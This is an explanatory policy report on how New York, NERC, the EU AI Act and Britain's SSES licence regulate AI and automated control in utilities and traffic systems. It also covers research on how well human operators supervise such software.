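On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened an inquiry into their use of AI. The inquiry covers gas, water and electric utilities, which must file "a complete inventory" of their uses of AI and disclose their policies and procedures for it (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, Utility Dive). According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), they must report twice a year and state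 what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

The commission's broad definition of AI covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A demand-forecasting system would therefore belong in the inventory even if an engineer makes every decision.

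Utility Dive quotes the commission's list of risks: hallucinations (false output stated as fact), biased algorithms, poor transparency, threats to privacy, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". A brittle model fails when conditions differ from those it was fitted to, so brittleness presumably includes distribution shift. The list does not mention feedback loops or proxy objectives.

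An inventory is a sensible start, because the commission said it did not know how widely utilities use AI. It knew of some examples, including National Grid's software that looks for spare capacity for large customers and the New York Power Authority's analysis of drone images to manage vegetation. A New York utility would have to list the processes in which it uses AI agents, but a utility without a reporting rule can keep them to itself. In September, South Carolina's public power company, Santee Cooper, announced that it would use AI agents to carry out processes with several steps, but it declined to tell journalists which ones.

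Such a list can easily be incomplete, as the state's own inventory is. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found from contract records that both the State Police and the homeland security department use Dataminr, an AI-powered threat monitor. The inventory includes the department's use but omits the State Police entirely. Utilities could leave similar gaps, especially where a supplier has built AI into a product they bought for another purpose.

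Even a complete inventory might reveal little about how people respond to the software. A utility could accurately report that it forecasts demand with classical machine learning whether its forecast settles down after retraining or alternates between two extremes for ever. To distinguish these cases, the commission would need to know what action the forecast leads to, how customers respond, and whether the utility retrains the model on data that its own actions have affected. To check whether the software has the wrong objective, the commission would need to know what quantity it minimises. The requirements that Walton and The News International describe include none of this information.

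The commission could ask for it later. It plans to evaluate the utilities' procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI, and Section 66 of New York's Public Service Law allows it to order reasonable improvements by gas and electric companies, in some cases after an investigation and a hearing. Regulators elsewhere have gone less far. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announced a docket on how AI could help utilities deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably.

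### Who decides in an American control room

NERC, the reliability body for the North American grid, makes people responsible for decisions, even when software advises them. Its mandatory standards require grid companies to staff their control rooms with certified operators, who decide when to switch lines or disconnect customers. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine learning in a way that fits this arrangement. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that gives operators recommendations to help them make faster, better-informed decisions.

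The arrangement makes it clear who is accountable, but a certificate is evidence of the operator's competence, not of the quality of the advice. NERC's authority also covers only the bulk power system, which excludes local distribution. It therefore extends to a mistaken forecast for the whole of Texas but not to a charging schedule that overloads the transformer on one street.

### When European law calls software a safety component

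Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern systems that it classes as high-risk. These include, under point 2 of Annex III, AI that the provider intends as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider is normally the company that developed the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

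Article 3 of the 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, which helps courts interpret the Act, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in data centres. Software used only for cybersecurity does not qualify.

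The table applies the recital to three kinds of system, with a second version of two of them.

| System | Does it directly protect infrastructure or people? | Can the infrastructure function without it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster that advises engineers | No | Not easily, since the operator needs some forecast | Not a safety component |
| Car-charging scheduler that minimises bills | No | Yes | Probably not a safety component |
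| Car-charging scheduler that enforces a transformer's limit | Yes | Yes | Probably a safety component |
| Signal controller that chooses green times to reduce delay | No, because fixed rules and a conflict monitor do this | Yes, on a stored timing plan | Probably not a safety component |
| Signal controller that gives slow pedestrians more time to cross | Yes | Yes | Probably a safety component |

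Whether the forecaster is a safety component is less clear than the table suggests. Low forecasts contributed to the power cuts during Winter Storm Elliott, so a lawyer could argue from Article 3 that a forecaster's failure endangers people. But engineers decide how much reserve to hold. The argument would be stronger if software set the reserve without an engineer's approval. A provider could also rely on Article 6, which exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only prepare material for a decision.

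For car charging, the classification gives companies a reason to leave transformer limits out of their AI software. A company that includes one may take on all the duties for high-risk AI, while a competitor whose software only minimises bills probably avoids them, even though that software is more likely to create the night-time peak. Regulators might argue that Article 3 covers the competitor too, because a fault that started hundreds of thousands of chargers together could endanger the grid. The first company can avoid the duties by enforcing the limit with a fixed rule that involves no AI. This would often be better engineering too, because a fixed limit is much easier to test.

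Some harmful behaviour models are too simple for the EU's AI Act to cover. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude basic predictions, such as averaging past values. A customer baseline like PJM's, which averages four past readings, would fall outside the Act.

### What the European duties would uncover

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Article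 73 requires incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure to be reported within two days.

Together, these duties should uncover most malfunctions. If a charging scheduler wrongly started charging every car at 6 p.m., the log would contain the commands, a supervisor could stop them, and a serious disruption would have to be reported.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This would be useful for a signal controller that learns from traffic it has already redirected. But a scheduler that always picks the cheapest hour can create a new peak in demand without learning anything, and the provision would not apply to it. It's debatable whether the provision covers a forecasting model that engineers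 refit by hand every month. A forecast that influences demand can also be accurate even if that demand overloads a cable, so a provider could reasonably deny that the forecast is biased.

Six months of logs would also be too short for slower loops. New car trips caused by better signal timing might take a year to become measurable, and a utility that wants to compare one January with the next needs at least 13 months of records. A company can keep its logs longer, but one that keeps them only for the minimum period could delete the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

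The risk assessment in Article 9 offers the best chance of finding a wrong objective. If a provider tested the thermostat controller only on overrides and energy saved, the controller would pass, even though it minimises overrides by choosing homes where people cannot afford more cooling. A careful provider would recognise heat as a foreseeable health risk and test indoor temperatures too. However, providers of systems in this category assess their own compliance, without an outside body, so one that overlooked the risk when choosing the objective could easily overlook it again in the assessment.

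### Two exemptions for infrastructure

The Act also exempts the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III from two provisions that could help reveal such a problem. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect of high-risk AI on fundamental rights before they use it, including who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses high-risk AI to make a decision that significantly affects them.

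The exclusion makes sense for a water-pressure monitor, which makes no decisions about particular people, but less sense for software that chooses whose heating to turn down. A city that installed a high-risk traffic-signal controller would not have to record in such an assessment that pedestrians might wait longer. Neither exemption applies to software for dispatching fire crews, because the Act lists emergency services separately, under point 5.

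Other European laws partly fill the gap. Data protection law gives people some rights when a fully automated decision significantly affects them, so a customer might obtain an explanation if a company's automated system switched off their heating. A pedestrian at a crossing almost certainly could not, because the signal controller does not make decisions about identified people.

### A deadline that moved

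Companies originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply with the rules for systems in Annex III. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadline as 2 December 2027. The amendments also clarify the Act's scope in several places, so a company that classified its software under the 2024 text should check that classification again.

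Under Article 111, systems already on the market by that date generally become subject to the rules only after a significant change in their design. Cities and utilities keep control software for many years. If refitting a model to new data does not count as such a change, a utility could keep retraining an old forecaster or controller long after 2027 without following the new rules, even though the software's behaviour might change with every update.

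### Britain's licence for controlling household demand

The British government plans to license businesses that use digital signals to control the flow of electricity into or out of household appliances and private electric cars, according to *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The licence would apply equally to a company using machine learning and one using a timetable. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) writes the regulations and licence conditions, while the energy regulator Ofgem handles applications and enforcement.

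Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), a decision published on 7 August, distinguishes two activities. A flexibility service provider offers customers a product, such as cheaper charging in return for letting a company choose the hours. A load controller sends the signals that change when the equipment runs. One company can do both. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)* (2025) sets out duties for each:

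- Every licensee must meet general conditions and requirements for financial and operational resilience.
- Load controllers must also meet cyber security requirements and follow certain industry codes.
- Flexibility service providers must also follow consumer protection rules.

Applicants without an electricity supply licence must give evidence on every relevant subject. Suppliers can skip the questions on management and finances, and those licensed to serve households can also skip some of the questions on consumer protection. Ofgem will exempt suppliers from individual conditions if their existing licences protect customers well enough. If Ofgem has not processed an application within nine months, the applicant automatically receives a licence. This avoids penalising companies for the regulator's delays, but a company could receive permission to control thousands of homes before anybody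 has finished checking its evidence.

As a last resort, Ofgem will be able to revoke the licence of a company that breaks the rules on the security of networks and information systems. DESNZ has also consulted on a separate cyber security profile for load controllers that control less than 300 megawatts in total. If that figure counts the full power of every device, it equals about 43,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each. The threshold is sensible for national risks but has little to do with local ones. A company with 10,000 chargers would control 70 megawatts, but if its customers lived close together, it could overload 1,000 transformers like the one in the ten-car example.

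The licence is not yet in operation. The consultation closed in February 2026, and DESNZ confirmed its approach in the government's response, *SSES Licensing consultation*. The government planned to lay regulations before Parliament and open applications by the end of the year. Ofgem's application form was still a draft in August because it depended on those regulations.

The licence is meant to reduce risks to grid stability, among others, and Ofgem links these specifically to large amounts of demand responding to signals. This makes the British plan more relevant to rebound peaks than New York's list of risks. But a regulator will find a local peak only if it can match the times when cars charge with the transformers that supply them. It would need information from both the network company, which knows about the transformers, and the load controller, which knows about the cars. The licence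 might also miss peaks caused by tariffs. If a supplier sets a cheap rate from 12.30 a.m. and owners program their own cars to use it, no company has sent a control signal. The existing rules on random delays in chargers would still apply, but they do little to protect a transformer.

Ofgem also published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It aims for AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills. It covers a far wider range of uses than the licence, including demand forecasts. A company that followed the guidance on fairness might well discover that its thermostat software kept choosing the hottest homes. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but energy companies remain responsible for what their AI does under their existing licences and the general law. A company that ignored the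 guidance would therefore face consequences only if the result broke another rule.

### Can people supervise automated control?

European law and NERC's standards both rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from aviation and medicine, and it suggests that they don't do it well.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without the aid. When its advice contradicted the instruments, they followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found a smaller effect in *Automation Bias*, a review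 of mainly medical studies. Wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice.

Expertise does not reliably stop people from relying too much on automation, though experienced operators should do better than students in a flying game. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found the problem in both experts and beginners, and simple practice and instructions did not remove it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be aware of this tendency, but the research gives little reason to expect awareness alone to change much.

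Excessive trust can be a reasonable response to software that is nearly always right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. An operator catches 35 per cent of the wrong ones, as the students did, and mistakenly rejects 1 per cent of the good ones. The operator then makes 3.5 correct rejections and 9.9 mistaken ones, so about three quarters of the interventions make matters worse. A manager who reviewed them would probably tell the operator to intervene less, and more wrong recommendations would then get through.

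Control software may also act too often or too quickly for anyone to check each action. Hangzhou's City Brain controlled more than 1,000 traffic signals. If each has a 90-second cycle, a supervisor would have more than 40,000 cycles an hour to review. On the British grid, equipment in the Dynamic Containment service has to respond within half a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each response. In these systems a person can set limits, watch for alarms and switch to a backup, but cannot judge individual decisions.

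Supervision has worked better where people had time and knowledge that the software lacked. Experts at EDF corrected demand forecasts by hand in the first weeks of the French lockdown because they knew why the old patterns no longer applied. Engineers in Manchester ignored many of Google's suggestions for traffic signals because they conflicted with the city's transport policy. The engineers recognised that the software was optimising for the wrong objective, which is harder than spotting a malfunction. They could do so only because the software suggested changes instead of making them, and because they remembered what the old timing was for.

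A feedback loop is much harder for a supervisor to notice. The thermostat controller's predictions would stay accurate throughout the heatwave, so a control room display would show no anomaly. Somebody who compared indoor temperatures in rich and poor households over several weeks would see the problem, but making that comparison is not a control room operator's job.

Projects such as AI4REALNET, which is developing AI assistants for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic control, could provide more relevant evidence than old flying experiments. If operators perform better with good advice, that is evidence that the software helps, but not that they can supervise it. To test supervision, researchers have to include wrong advice and a comparison group that works without the software. With 50 planted errors and a detection rate of about 35 per cent, they could estimate the rate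 to within about 13 percentage points. In ordinary operation, a system that was wrong once in 100 times would need 5,000 recommendations to produce as many errors, and most of them might go unnoticed. A good test would also include advice that fully achieves the wrong goal, such as a signal plan that cuts vehicle delay by making a bus wait.

### Lighter or stricter rules

The strongest reason for light regulation is that automated control can do a lot of good. Sygensys expected large savings from smart charging in Britain, and unmanaged car charging and badly timed signals cause problems too. Citizens Advice, a British consumer charity, supports the new licence but also regards automation as the key to letting households benefit from flexible demand without giving up comfort or constantly changing their settings. Rules that make managed charging expensive could leave car owners with fixed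 hours of cheap electricity, an approach that performed worse than central management in Alberta.

Licensing can also duplicate work that a regulator has already done. Of the 33 organisations that answered Ofgem's consultation, 18 would need the new licence, and half of those were already licensed as electricity suppliers. Exempting them from duplicate conditions is reasonable. A new company with a better charging algorithm also can't spread the cost of an application over millions of customers, as established suppliers can.

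Customers cannot choose another local grid, and the people harmed may not be the company's customers. If an aggregator's schedule overloads a transformer, the neighbours lose power too, and they can override only their own thermostats and chargers. Punishing harm after it happens can also be very slow. FERC settled the last of the Maine baseline cases almost 13 years after the payments stopped.

Regulators could make rules stricter without adding paperwork. Citizens Advice argues that some parts of the British regime should focus more on outcomes. That approach suits feedback loops and wrong objectives particularly well, because both are visible in results even when the software works as designed. A regulator could limit how much demand a company's chargers may add to one transformer, or how many homes its thermostats may leave above a given temperature, and let the company decide how to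 comply. A company would then gain nothing by calling its software a forecasting tool instead of a safety component.

An outcome limit also has weaknesses. Companies may stay just within the limit on whatever the regulator measures, and they could meet a limit on average indoor temperature even if a few homes were dangerously hot. The regulator also has to know what would have happened without the software, so it could require a randomly chosen control group. Suppose a company manages 100,000 cars and saves each owner £100 a year. Leaving 2,000 cars out of the automated schedule for three months would cost their owners a total of £50,000, which the company could refund at a cost of 50p for each car in the programme. To measure effects on transformers, the company would have to leave out whole neighbourhoods instead of scattered cars, and the network company would have to share its readings.
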